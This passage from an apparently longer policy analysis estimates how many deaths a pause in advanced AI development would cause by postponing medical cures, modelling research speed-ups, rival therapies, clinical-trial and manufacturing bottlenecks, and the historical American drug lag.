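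This is another reason, unrelated to safety research, for Bostrom's advice to pause late. It holds only if laboratories are allowed to use the new system during the pause. Bostrom mentions specialised uses of AGI that wouldn't require a full release. But if developers restrict the system to testing, medical researchers have to use older models, and some or all of the advantage disappears. This is less of a problem under Amodei's proposal, because companies would keep training models and progress would, he says, still seem fast. In that case r would keep rising throughout the delay.

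Some people who want a slowdown go further and argue that medicine doesn't need the general-purpose systems they fear, because it could rely on narrow ones. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky (2026) argues that AlphaFold succeeded because it concentrated on one well-defined problem, and that current AI is already helping to find drugs, predict which will be toxic and run trials efficiently. She is a doctor at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has campaigned for a pause. If a pause covered only general systems, developers could keep improving narrow ones, and r would rise.

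It may be hard to decide which medical AI to exempt from a pause. A narrow model that handled viral genomes as well as GPT-4 handled language might be very useful to someone designing a pandemic, so a pause meant to prevent that danger might have to cover some medical AI too. Amodei also doubts how much narrow tools can speed up biology. He calls AlphaFold a revolutionary breakthrough, but the AI he has in mind for his tenfold speed-up does nearly everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments, directing them and inventing new methods. If he is right, tools that only analyse data will leave r far below k, however good they get.

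Evidence about the size of r is mostly indirect and comes from arguments about other questions. Javorsky points out that American approvals of new drugs have been flat for decades, even though by some estimates the doubling time of medical knowledge fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he fell ill, the listed five-year survival rate for patients like him was 20%, and when she looked again 14 years later it was 21.9%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with much of her essay and writes that AI was supposed to change all this but so far hasn't.

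These are fair reasons to distrust promises about cancer, but they don't measure r. A five-year survival rate describes people diagnosed at least five years earlier, so the newer figure mostly covers patients treated before today's AI existed. It would not reflect a drug that AI helped to discover last year. Most of the growth in medical knowledge happened without AI, so it isn't evidence about AI either. If anything, it suggests that much more research can produce few extra cures, which is a reason for caution about k.

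An impressive tool can also lead people to overestimate r. AlphaFold, for example, could greatly speed up one step of a project and still leave r close to 1, because the other steps take as long as before. Suppose working out the shape of a protein takes up a fifth of a project, and a new program makes that step instant. The project still takes four fifths as long as before, so r is 1.25.

If k is about 10, the uncertainty about r matters little, because any r between 1 and 2 gives a ratio between 0.9 and 0.8. It matters much more to someone with modest expectations of AI. If k is 3, the same range of r gives ratios from 0.67 down to 0.33, so a delay could cause half as many deaths as it first appeared to.

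### When another route gets there first

In the model above, AI carries on from where human researchers stopped. There may also be a rival, a treatment that people are developing along quite different lines and would finish without advanced AI. Call the year in which it reaches patients B, and the year in which AI's cure would reach them without a delay A. Patients get whichever comes first, so with a delay of N years the cure comes in year A + N or year B, whichever is earlier. If B is later than A, then

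shift = the smaller of N and B − A.

If B is earlier than A, the shift is zero.

Suppose that without a delay, AI would bring a cure for some disease in 2036, and that a gene therapy already in development will cure the same disease in 2039.

| Length of the delay | AI's cure | Gene therapy | Patients get a cure in | Shift (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2038 | 2039 | 2038 | 2 |
| 5 years | 2041 | 2039 | 2039 | 3 |
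| 10 years | 2046 | 2039 | 2039 | 3 |

If the disease kills a million people a year, the ten-year delay causes 3 million deaths. Multiplying annual deaths by the length of the delay would give 10 million. If the gene therapy were due in 2035, a delay of any length would cause no deaths from this disease, because AI's cure would not have been needed.

Rival treatments often save only some patients. If the gene therapy saves half of them, the ten-year delay causes 3 million deaths before 2039 and half a million in each of the next seven years. The total is 6.5 million, compared with 3 million if the therapy saved everyone.

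The cap applies even when k is enormous, although a head start is then worth almost nothing. The cap depends only on whether the rival therapy arrives during the window that the delay opens, here from 2036 to 2046. A therapy that arrives in 2060 comes too late for anyone who dies in that window. For most diseases nobody knows B to within a decade, so any estimate of B − A is very uncertain.

If AI would use what researchers learn during the delay, and a separate therapy is also being developed, the shift is the smaller of N(1 − r/k) and B − A. With r at 2 and k at 10, a five-year delay would move AI's cure in the table from 2036 to 2040 rather than 2041, but patients would have the gene therapy in 2039, so the shift would be three years. A two-year delay would move AI's cure to the middle of 2037, before the gene therapy arrives, so the gene therapy would not reduce the shift.

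### Money and talent that now go to AI

Javorsky argues that the race to build superintelligence is slowing ordinary medical research. If so, delaying AI could speed that research up. The National Cancer Institute, which pays for most of the fundamental research on cancer in the United States, had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2025. She compares this with the $540 billion that private investors were expected to spend on building superintelligence in 2026, about 75 times as much. Biotechnology's share of investment is at its lowest in 20 years, and she says companies with promising ideas struggle to raise money.

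In *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, Dubach makes a similar complaint about what he calls a misallocation of capital. He puts spending on AI infrastructure at $690 billion a year, and thinks the greatest concentration of technical talent in history has gone into chatbots when it could have gone into scientific tools like AlphaFold.

If some of this money and talent moved to medicine during a pause, r would rise. One per cent of $540 billion is $5.4 billion, three quarters of the cancer institute's budget. If the extra effort raised r from 2 to 3, with k at 10, the shift ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.7, and a ten-year pause would cause 392 million deaths instead of 448 million. For the pause to cause no deaths, r would have to reach 10, which a larger research budget seems unlikely to achieve.

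The argument is much stronger if AI would do little for medicine, as Javorsky believes. She thinks the main obstacles to curing cancer are badly arranged incentives, missing data and the pace of biology, and that more intelligence wouldn't help much with those. Suppose advanced AI would make research only 1.5 times as fast (k = 1.5), while redirected money and existing tools would make it twice as fast during a pause. The ratio is then 1 − 2/1.5, or −1/3, so a three-year pause would bring the cure forward by a year and save lives even if AI were perfectly safe.

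It is far from certain that medicine would get the money, though. Investors put $540 billion into AI because they expect to earn it back. If they couldn't, most would probably look for the next best return, which might be office software, property, or more data centres to run existing models. The cancer institute's budget is public money, so a halt to private spending on AI wouldn't increase it. Biotechnology's falling share of investment also doesn't prove that it has lost funding, because its share would fall if investors spent the same amount on it as before and vastly more on AI.

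In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Javorsky describes progress against cancer as one of the noblest uses for both capital and talent. But she also says there is already an oversupply of brilliant scientists. If so, sending more of them into medicine would achieve little, and only the capital could help.

The argument about talent is stronger on Amodei's view of biology than on hers. If a handful of exceptional people make most of the important discoveries, medicine loses a lot whenever one of them goes into AI. Amodei may be an example himself, since he worked as a biologist on methods for measuring proteins before spending twelve years on AI. But few engineers at AI companies have that kind of background, and the rest would need years to become useful in a laboratory.

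A very long halt might also produce more capable researchers. Some opponents of AGI would rather use drugs or other biotechnology to make people more intelligent. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, have proposed creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the eventual transition to superintelligence. Such people could presumably do medical research too. Because they would first have to grow up, they could raise r during a delay of several decades but not during one of five years.

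### Bostrom's falling death rates

Bostrom accounts for non-AI progress by asking how the best date for launching AGI would change if death rates fell before the launch. He accepts that effective treatments for ageing could make the best date considerably later. These treatments might come from AI less capable than AGI, from limited uses of AGI, or from medical research that doesn't use AI. He considers them more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

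If everyone became confident that treatments that don't exist yet would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, most people could expect to be alive in 50 years. It might then make sense to wait that long while safety researchers reduced the risk from AI to very little. Bostrom says people would face no more risk of death during that wait than they now face in less than ten years. If the risk of death also fell by 90%, five years at the present risk and 45 years at a tenth of it would add up to 9.5 years' worth of present risk.

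In the optimistic case described earlier, where the yearly risk of death falls to 1 in 1,400 before launch, his model still recommends only somewhat longer pauses. Deaths during the pause account for hardly any of the remaining case for launching soon. His discount rate of 3% is about 40 times the yearly risk of death, so the model favours launching mainly because it places less value on a better life the later it begins.

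Critics object that Bostrom never considers how likely a breakthrough in life extension is without AGI. He divides safety research into four phases with different rates of progress, and separately models safety tests and what to do when a system fails them. He gives life extension without AGI only a couple of paragraphs and some tables, which suppose it has already happened. In his main results, many of which favor launching quickly, he therefore gives it a probability of about zero without explaining why. The critics have a point. Bostrom's defenders reply that he did model the possibility, but he worked out only what would follow from a breakthrough, not how likely one is.

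Medical progress over the next 20 to 40 years might save people who are now 30 or 40, even without advanced AI. Leaving out that possibility matters less when estimating deaths from a short delay than from a long one. If AI on schedule would end most deaths in 2036 and a delay moves that to 2046, a treatment for ageing that arrives in 2056 comes too late for anyone who dies because of the delay. The omission would matter a great deal in a comparison with never building AGI, or with a ban lasting half a century.

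Even an early medical breakthrough has to be fairly likely to reduce the expected deaths from a delay by much. Suppose AGI is ready now and would cure nearly everything at once, and that without AGI there is a one in five chance of a breakthrough that cuts deaths by 90% in five years' time. A ten-year delay would then cause ten years' worth of deaths at the present rate if there is no breakthrough and 5.5 years' worth if there is one, for an average of 9.1. A 50-year delay would cause 41.9 years' worth on average, compared with 50 if there were no chance of a breakthrough.

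The chance of a breakthrough is worth far more to a government that can change its plans. It could wait five years, then launch AGI if there had been no breakthrough or wait another 45 years if there had. On average, this policy would lead to as many deaths as now occur in 5.9 years, and it would still give safety researchers the full 50 years in one case out of five. Bostrom recommends similar flexibility about safety tests, saying the launch date should depend on their results.

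## Trials, manufacture and delivery: when a bottleneck makes the delay cheaper

Medicine is probably short of trial patients, good data, factories and money rather than intelligence, as many doctors and biologists argue. They say a superintelligence would also have to wait for these, and conclude that delaying AI would cause few deaths. That conclusion follows only if people can get through the slow steps, such as running trials and building factories, during the delay.

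### What holds medicine back besides intelligence

In *Will AI solve medicine?*, a 2025 episode of their podcast *Hard Drugs*, Dattani and Trefethen ask what AI could do at each step of drug development. Trefethen says many of his friends in San Francisco expect hundreds of millions of AI scientists to use as few experiments as possible to work out how the body goes wrong, after which an AI doctor will prescribe everyone a daily set of pills. He says people who have developed drugs tend to answer with Eroom's law, the observation that new drugs keep getting harder and more expensive to develop. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, under which computer chips keep getting cheaper.

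| Step | Where AI might help | What would still be slow |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate drug | Designing proteins, spotting new uses for old drugs | Collecting data on rare and neglected diseases |
| Testing it in models | Building "virtual cells" | Checking them against laboratory experiments |
| Proving that it works | Designing trials, finding patients, suggesting early signs of success | Waiting for patients to get better or worse |
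| Proving that it is safe | Modelling the liver and clashes between drugs | Treating enough people to see rare side effects |
| Making and delivering it | Finding good combinations of cheap existing drugs | Building factories, training specialists |
| Paying for it | Not much | Finding money for diseases of the poor, rare diseases and antibiotics |
| Winning trust | Giving people better information, perhaps | Trefethen calls this the biggest wild card |
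| Ambition | Offering advice | Finding the political will to act on it |

Neither of them thinks AI will cure all disease within a decade. Trefethen is the more hopeful of the two, and expects sudden jumps in some parts of science, like the one AI has already brought to the study of proteins.

Javorsky similarly told the Center for Humane Technology that AI can produce many new molecules for treating cancer, but nobody can increase the supply of patients to try them on or tumours to test. More than 90% of the treatments that work in mice don't work in people. She added that biology has no basic rules for an AI to reason from, and that computers covering the whole earth couldn't simulate one human body for a minute. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has needed such a simulation to find a drug. Her point about data is stronger. AlphaFold learned from a public database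 of protein structures that scientists had filled over decades, and Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that cancer has no such database. Scientists could collect the data only as fast as people age.

Amodei, the best-known optimist, accepts most of this. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
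- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could hardly predict them better than people do.
- Laws, habits and governments get in the way, and a well-behaved AI would respect them.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

He thinks a project such as a cure for cancer may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. So both sides agree that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how much of the work they hold up. The number of deaths a delay causes also depends on the stage of the work at which the bottleneck occurs.

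### A wait that begins after the discovery

At the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres, Oracle's chairman Larry Ellison said AI could lead to a cancer vaccine devised within 48 hours. David Ricks, head of the drug company Eli Lilly, says AI is far from curing cancer and that models trained on human language aren't particularly good at chemistry or biology (Fortune, 2026).

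Suppose Ellison is right about the 48 hours, but trials, manufacturing and distribution then take ten years. If AI arrives at the start of 2036, patients get the vaccine in 2046. If AI arrives five years later, they get it in 2051. The ten-year wait is far longer than the discovery, but it doesn't shorten the five-year delay. Slow trials are therefore a good reason not to expect the vaccine soon, but not a reason to think that delaying AI would be harmless.

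This holds as long as the wait is the same in both cases. If other reforms cut it from ten years to eight by 2041, the late vaccine arrives in 2049 and the shift is three years. But if those reforms would also have shortened the last part of the earlier trials, the early vaccine would arrive sooner too, and the shift would be more than three years.

### Slow steps in the middle of the research

A biologist who is still looking for a cure spends much of her time waiting for experiments to finish, for example while mice grow old. AI could help her design experiments and interpret the results faster, but the mice would take just as long to age whether or not AI was paused.

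Let f be the share of ordinary research time that goes on steps AI can speed up, and k the factor by which it speeds up those steps. AI then takes (1 − f) + f/k years to do what people do in one year. A delay of N years gives people time to do N years of work, which would have taken AI N × (1 − f + f/k) years. The cure slips by the difference:

shift = N × f × (1 − 1/k).

If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast, the shift ratio is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. A ten-year delay in AI would then delay the cure by four and a half years. Even an AI that did its half of the work instantly would raise the ratio only to 0.5.

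In the table, k stays at 10 for the steps that AI can speed up, and the assumption is still that AI would eventually cut yearly deaths from 62 million to 6 million.

| Share of the work AI speeds up (f) | Speed-up of the whole project | Shift ratio | Deaths per year of delay (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 0.23 | 13 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.45 | 25 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 0.68 | 38 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 0.81 | 45 |
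| 100% | 10 | 0.90 | 50 |

An earlier estimate gave a ratio of 0.82 when half of medical progress sped up tenfold and the fast and slow halves produced cures independently. Here every cure has to pass through both fast and slow steps, so the slow steps delay all of them.

Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up already allows for slow experiments, so it would be a mistake to apply this discount to it. A whole project can go ten times as fast only if AI can speed up at least nine tenths of the work, because 1/(1 − 0.9) is 10. His critics have to believe that the share is much smaller. Nobody has measured it for medicine as a whole, and it surely differs between a skin infection and dementia.

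Amodei has an argument for a high share. AI may be unable to speed up an experiment, but it could choose better experiments and so need fewer. Suppose each attempt to find a drug takes four years, and people would need five attempts while AI would need two. The search takes 20 years without AI and eight with it, a speed-up of 2.5 and a ratio of 0.6.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a more general version of the same idea. Jones, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, treats research as a large set of tasks, some for machines and some for people, and asks how fast a laboratory can go on a fixed budget. If AI does a share f of the tasks k times as cheaply as people would, his model implies that research speeds up by a factor of

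(1 − f + f × k⁻ᵃ)^(−1/a), with a = θ/(θ − 1).

θ is a negative number that measures how badly one slow task holds up the rest. In the strictest case, θ is minus infinity, a is 1, and the formula gives the 1.8 in the table. If θ is −1, the same AI speeds up research by a factor of 2.3, and the ratio rises from 0.45 to 0.57. The gain comes from moving money saved on the fast tasks to the slow ones. This helps when a slow task is short of equipment or staff, which money can buy, but not when the laboratory is waiting for mice to age.

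As before, the ratio goes back to 1 if people spend the delay on work that AI wouldn't have needed, such as breeding the wrong mice.

### A cure that people find first

Some cures are already in trials. If the drug works and AI can't speed up its trial, the trial determines when patients get it, so a delay in AI doesn't delay the cure.

Alzheimer's disease could fit any of these cases, depending on who finds the cure and how. Suppose that it kills two million people a year, that a delay moves advanced AI from 2036 to 2041, and that any cure takes eight years to get through trials and reach everyone who needs it.

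| How the cure is found | Patients get it if AI comes in 2036 | Patients get it if AI comes in 2041 | Shift (years) | Extra deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI designs it from scratch in a year | 2045 | 2050 | 5 | 10 |
| It needs 30 years of ordinary research from 2026, and AI makes half of that ten times as fast | 2055 | 2057.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| People find it in 2034 | 2042 | 2042 | 0 | 0 |

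Every row contains the same eight-year wait, so it has no effect on the shifts.

The history of Alzheimer's research makes it unwise to count on people finding the cure first. Trefethen reports in *AI for Alzheimer's* (2026) that more than 100 drugs for the disease have gone into trials since 2000 and almost all of them failed. He attributes the failures to the disease's complexity, since many genes and outside causes interact for decades in an organ that is hard to study and to get drugs into. Trefethen now works for the OpenAI Foundation, which was finalising more than $100 million in grants for Alzheimer's research.

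If someone assigns a 20% chance to people finding a cure first and 40% to each of the other two rows, the five-year delay causes 5.8 million expected deaths from Alzheimer's, compared with the 10 million given by plain multiplication.

### How long trials take, and how often they fail

Teslo writes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials succeeds. Companies usually test a drug in three phases, starting with small studies of safety and dosage and ending with a large Phase III trial meant to win approval. On average, 57.8% of Phase III trials succeed, which implies that only about one in six drugs that enter trials reaches Phase III.

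A trial's length depends mostly on what outcome the researchers are waiting for. Phase III trials for osteoporosis enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because few break a bone in any one year. These trials cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Javorsky says trials for cancer and Alzheimer's mostly need to follow people for five or six years. Earlier phases, recruitment and the regulator's review take additional time.

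The time from approval to wide use varies too much for an average to be useful. Once Egypt decided to test and treat everybody for hepatitis C, it took only a few years to cut the infection from over 10% of its people to nearly none. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries in five to ten years. Javorsky gives a contrasting example, CAR-T, which reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer. It costs more than $400,000, and many patients who might benefit can't get it.

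No drug billed as an AI discovery had reached the market by the end of 2025. ForkLog reports that several had reached Phase II, which tests whether a drug works in a few hundred patients, when one AI drug company, Recursion, bought another, Exscientia, for $688 million and some research programmes closed. The magazine Arts & Opinion claims that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeed in Phase I, compared with 40 to 60% in the past, but it cites no study.

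Even if that claim is true, the gain is smaller than it seems. Phase I mainly tests safety. Raising its success rate from 50% to 85% would raise the overall rate from 10% to 17%, if the later phases stayed as they are, and it wouldn't make any trial shorter. Most drugs fail later, when researchers test whether they help patients, and a handful of Phase II trials are too few to show whether AI has improved those odds.

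The success rate matters more if Javorsky is right that patients are the scarce resource. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and ten of them work. An AI that only proposes more drugs would add no new treatments, because the trials are full, so delaying it would cause no deaths. But an AI that proposes better drugs, so that 30 out of 100 work, would triple the number of new treatments, which is a speed-up of 3 and a shift ratio of 0.67. With the same number of trials, the speed-up could never exceed 10, because all 100 drugs would then work.

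### Whether AI could shorten the trials

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug that obviously works gets through trials much faster, as the Covid-19 vaccines did. He expects AI-designed drugs to take about a year from start to finish.

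Standard sample-size calculations support his claim about the size of trials. A trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to show that a drug cuts the two-year death rate from 50% to 45%, but only about a dozen in each group to show a cut from 50% to 5%. But doctors still have to follow the patients for two years in both trials.

Teslo says this confuses a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. Her example is osteoporosis, where researchers can test drugs on rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after menopause. Results in these rats predict results in humans so well that 83.7% of Phase III trials succeed. But the trials are still as long and expensive as ever, and companies don't want to pay for them, so only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

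Her example shows that a high success rate doesn't shorten a trial, but it doesn't quite refute Amodei, who is talking about drugs with much larger effects. If 2% of untreated women break a bone each year, a trial of a drug that prevented every fracture would need about 400 women in each group for one year, rather than 10,000 women for three years. The trial would need more women if the comparison group took an existing drug.

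Safety testing is harder to speed up, as Dattani and Trefethen also think. However well a drug works, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. Some harms take years to appear. Dying patients may accept the risk of undiscovered harms, but healthy people who would take a drug for prevention have less reason to, and much of the promise of AI medicine is in prevention.

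A commenter at Asimov Press says short trials would be enough only if one of two conditions held. AI would need a substitute for patients, such as a simulation or lab-grown organs, that gives answers perhaps 100 times as fast as a trial and predicts the human result with 99% certainty. Or its drugs would have to work so well that every patient is perfectly healthy, by every available measure, within a few months, in which case few people would insist on 15 years of follow-up.

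For ageing, the second condition is the more useful one. If a treatment made 80-year-olds measurably younger within a year, nobody would need decades to see that it worked. But a drug that only slowed ageing by half would make little visible difference for years, so researchers would need an early sign, such as a blood marker, that reliably predicted longer life and that regulators trusted. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a measure of success in osteoporosis trials. She says the delay came from companies keeping their trial data to themselves, little incentive to pay for work that would benefit everyone, and a long, obscure approval process, rather than from the science.

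People could fix much of this without waiting for AI. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, without separate permission from the national regulator, and people in the industry told Teslo that these trials start about twice as fast as American ones. She would like the United States to copy this system. Doing so would also help AI design better drugs, which requires data from human patients that only trials can provide.

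If AI could shorten trials, a delay would usually cause more deaths. The exception is a drug that only AI can find. Its trials begin after AI arrives and take equally long in both cases, so the shift is still N. When slow experiments are part of the research, shortening them raises f. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the ratio from 0.45 to 0.81. The delay would also postpone a cure that people find before AI arrives. In the Alzheimer's example, people find the drug in 2034 and patients get it in 2042. If AI makes the remaining work go twice as fast, patients get the drug in 2039 with AI on schedule and in the middle of 2041 with AI five years late. That shift of two and a half years causes five million deaths, whereas the table counted none.

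So the optimists' reply counts against a delay only if regulators, companies and patients cooperate with the AI, and the pessimists' objection favours a delay only if people do useful slow work in the meantime.

### Factories, money and cures that already exist

Manufacturing can delay a cure for as long as a trial does. Chemists know how to make cheap copies of most ordinary pills, so Trefethen is most hopeful about AI that finds new uses for those pills. Antibodies, gene therapies and transplants are much harder to make and deliver, and many need an expert to administer them. If AI's cures cost as much as CAR-T, treating the 56 million people they might save each year would cost $22 trillion, about a fifth of everything the world produces in a year.

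Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) run Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate most work. In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, they argue that the main obstacle to new medicine is that the world economy is too small. A bigger research budget in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed industries that didn't exist yet, such as plants for making liquid helium.

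Javorsky also thinks that something other than intelligence holds medicine back, but the bottleneck in their argument is one that AI could ease. If medicine needs a much richer world, and general-purpose AI is the fastest way to get one, then delaying that AI delays the medicine, and narrow medical tools couldn't make up for it. How long the treatments are delayed depends on how fast the economy would grow without the AI. Suppose new treatments need an economy four times as large as today's. That takes 47 years at 3% growth a year without the AI, and less than eight at 20% with it. Twenty per cent is Amodei's dream scenario for developing countries, so it is a generous figure for the whole world. At these rates the economy grows about six times as fast with the AI, so a five-year delay in AI delays the treatments by 4.2 years.

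Many people also die because they don't get treatments that doctors already have. Some live too far from a clinic, some can't pay, and some don't trust the doctor. Companies abandon some drugs that work. Javorsky points out that few companies can make money from new antibiotics, because doctors have to use them sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant. Marcus's piece on her essay repeats another of her examples, the drug tanespimycin, and notes that an expiring patent can end the testing of a drug that works. Trefethen's foundation plans to test lithium orotate and an old shingles vaccine against Alzheimer's, because no company has a reason to pay for those trials.

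Suppose existing treatments could save ten million of the 62 million people who die each year, but nobody gets the treatments to them. A count of the deaths caused by delaying AI should include these ten million only if AI would prevent them.

| What happens to the ten million | Yearly deaths before AI's cures (millions) | Yearly deaths after AI's cures (millions) | Extra deaths per year of delay (millions) |
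|---|---|---|---|
| AI gets the treatments to them | 62 | 6 | 56 |
| Nobody ever does | 62 | 16 | 46 |
| Governments and charities do, without AI | 52 | 6 | 46 |

The delay causes 46 million deaths if the ten million people would all die, or all survive, regardless of what happens to AI. It causes 56 million only if their survival depends on AI.

AI's own cures might spread just as unevenly. If they never reached a quarter of the people they could save, yearly deaths would settle at 20 million instead of 6 million, and a year's delay would cause 42 million deaths instead of 56 million. If the cures did reach those people, but got to poor countries ten years after rich ones with or without the delay, the figure would stay at 56 million, because the delay would still push back their arrival in every country by one year.

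Amodei is hopeful about access, though less confident than he is about the science. He points out that an organised campaign eradicated smallpox, that a malaria vaccine given once would be much easier to deliver than repeated treatment, and that releasing altered mosquitoes might stop the disease without treating millions of people individually. Dattani notes that eradicating smallpox cost less in total than the malaria eradication programme spent in a year. She and Trefethen think that hepatitis C, rabies and perhaps HIV could also be eliminated in many countries with existing tools. If they are right, governments could save many of those ten million people whether or not AI is delayed.

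## What past delays in medicine show

Regulators, companies and bad luck have delayed many medicines, and the dates are on record. These cases show how much of a delay reaches patients, though they can't show how much advanced AI would do for medicine. Researchers have studied one American law longer than any other case.

### The American drug lag

Until 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could reject a new drug only for being unsafe, and it had to decide by a deadline. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works and removed the deadline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas estimate in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, though they admit that the data are crude.

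The number of drugs with a new active ingredient reaching the American market also fell, from about 41 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many there would have been without the law. He assumed that companies want more drugs to sell when prescriptions and spending on doctors rise, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. He fitted this model to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict 41 new drugs a year for the later period. He attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law.

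Peltzman's evidence suggests that the missing drugs weren't just useless ones. He found that sales of new drugs before 1962 held up well over their first four years. If doctors had often fallen for exaggerated claims, sales should have dropped as they learned better. He put the net loss to patients at $330 to $400 million a year, about the same as a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions. That figure can't be converted directly into deaths, because a drug can be worth buying without saving anyone's life.

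The weak point in Peltzman's estimate is its baseline, because the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman uses an equation to attribute that fall to weaker demand, but it relies on only 15 years of data and has no measure of how hard new drugs had become to find. Grabowski and his colleagues list other possible causes. Researchers might have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s, and better safety science made testing more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that companies would have tested fewer risky drugs even if the FDA had stopped working for a couple of years.

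To separate the law's effect from these other causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its former level in the United States and about a third in Britain. After allowing for the British trend, they concluded that the law roughly doubled the cost of each new drug, which explains a little over a third of the total rise in cost. They deliberately chose assumptions that would understate the law's effect. For instance, British companies also sold drugs in America, so the American law probably discouraged some British research. If the law caused only a third of the shortfall in new drugs, it deprived patients of about eight new drugs a year instead of 25.

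Wardell's *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) compared the two countries drug by drug for 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. When both countries got a drug but at different times, Britain was first about twice as often. Seidman points out in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that this method assumes the two countries regulated drugs much more similarly before 1962 than after. That is doubtful, because Britain had no safety review before marketing until 1963, whereas the United States had required one since 1938.

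Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, concluded that Britain had gained on balance from having more new drugs. New drugs did more harm there only because there were more of them, and that harm was a tiny part of all harm from drugs. He also warned that doctors had little data for measuring the benefits.

### Counting deaths from the lag

Wardell estimated the deaths caused by the delay of one drug, nitrazepam, a fairly safe sleeping pill that reached American patients in 1971, five years after British ones. Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, gives Wardell's figure as more than 3,700 American deaths from the more dangerous pills that people took instead. The drug was finished and British patients were already taking it. Only approval was missing, so the full delay in approval became a delay in American patients getting the drug.

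Henninger, who wrote editorials on drug regulation for the *Wall Street Journal*, also describes beta blockers, heart drugs that he says reached Europe in 1967 and the United States in 1976. Critics of the FDA estimated that they save at least 10,000 lives a year among people who have had a heart attack. The nine-year delay almost certainly caused far fewer than the 90,000 deaths this would imply, because the large trials showing that beta blockers keep heart-attack patients alive reported only in the early 1980s. Before then, nobody knew the drugs would save these patients, so an earlier approval couldn't have saved 10,000 of them a year. American doctors could also prescribe propranolol, the best known beta blocker, for irregular heartbeats from the late 1960s. An earlier approval would have helped some patients with high blood pressure.

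Estimates of the lag's length differ partly because they count different drugs. A Tufts University study of 46 drugs that the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986 found that 72% had been available abroad, on average 5.5 years earlier. If the other 28% had no lag, the average over all 46 was about four years. *The drug lag* compares the United States with Britain alone and gives a lag of 1.9 years for both 1978 to 1982 and 1983 to 1987. The lag was 5.1 years for respiratory drugs but 0.8 years for drugs against infections, so an average is a poor guide to the deaths from any one disease.

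*The drug lag issue* (1992), a review of the research, lists Sweden and Norway, along with the United States, as slow to introduce new drugs. Today, according to Brown University School of Public Health (2026), drugs with a clear advantage over existing treatments reach most rich countries at about the same time, and the FDA is a few weeks faster than its counterparts. Companies tend to bring less useful drugs to the United States first, perhaps because other governments bargain harder over prices.

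### Philipson's $10 trillion a year

Recent versions of the old argument use much larger numbers. Philipson (2026), in *The FDA’s New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, says that cutting one year from the roughly ten years of development and approval would be worth about $10 trillion, and cutting one to six years would be worth $10 to $49 trillion. The Daily Signal's *The Trump Administration’s Best Healthcare Idea Isn’t the One Getting Attention* (2026) gives a wider range of $4 to $61 trillion for patients and manufacturers together.

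Philipson is an economist and former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Unleash Prosperity Now, the advocacy arm of a group where he is a senior fellow, published the full report, *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA* (Unleash Prosperity, *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases*, 2026). The announcement doesn't name a funder.

The method starts from what people would be willing to pay. Philipson's example is someone who would pay $100 a year to brush his teeth but pays only $5 for the toothbrush, so he values it at 20 times its price. For medical products, Philipson puts the multiple at about 15. If nearly all of the $10 trillion goes to patients, that multiple implies roughly $670 billion of spending on drugs and devices. With a multiple of 5, the same spending would be worth $3.3 trillion to patients.

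Macias (2026), in *FDA delays cost Americans trillions and slow lifesaving drugs, new report says*, reports that the gain includes new products that companies would develop because faster approval made research more profitable. That part of the gain doesn't come from ending a delay. The rest depends on patients getting each product earlier by the full time saved, which is a reasonable assumption for a finished drug if insurers pay for it as soon as the FDA allows it.

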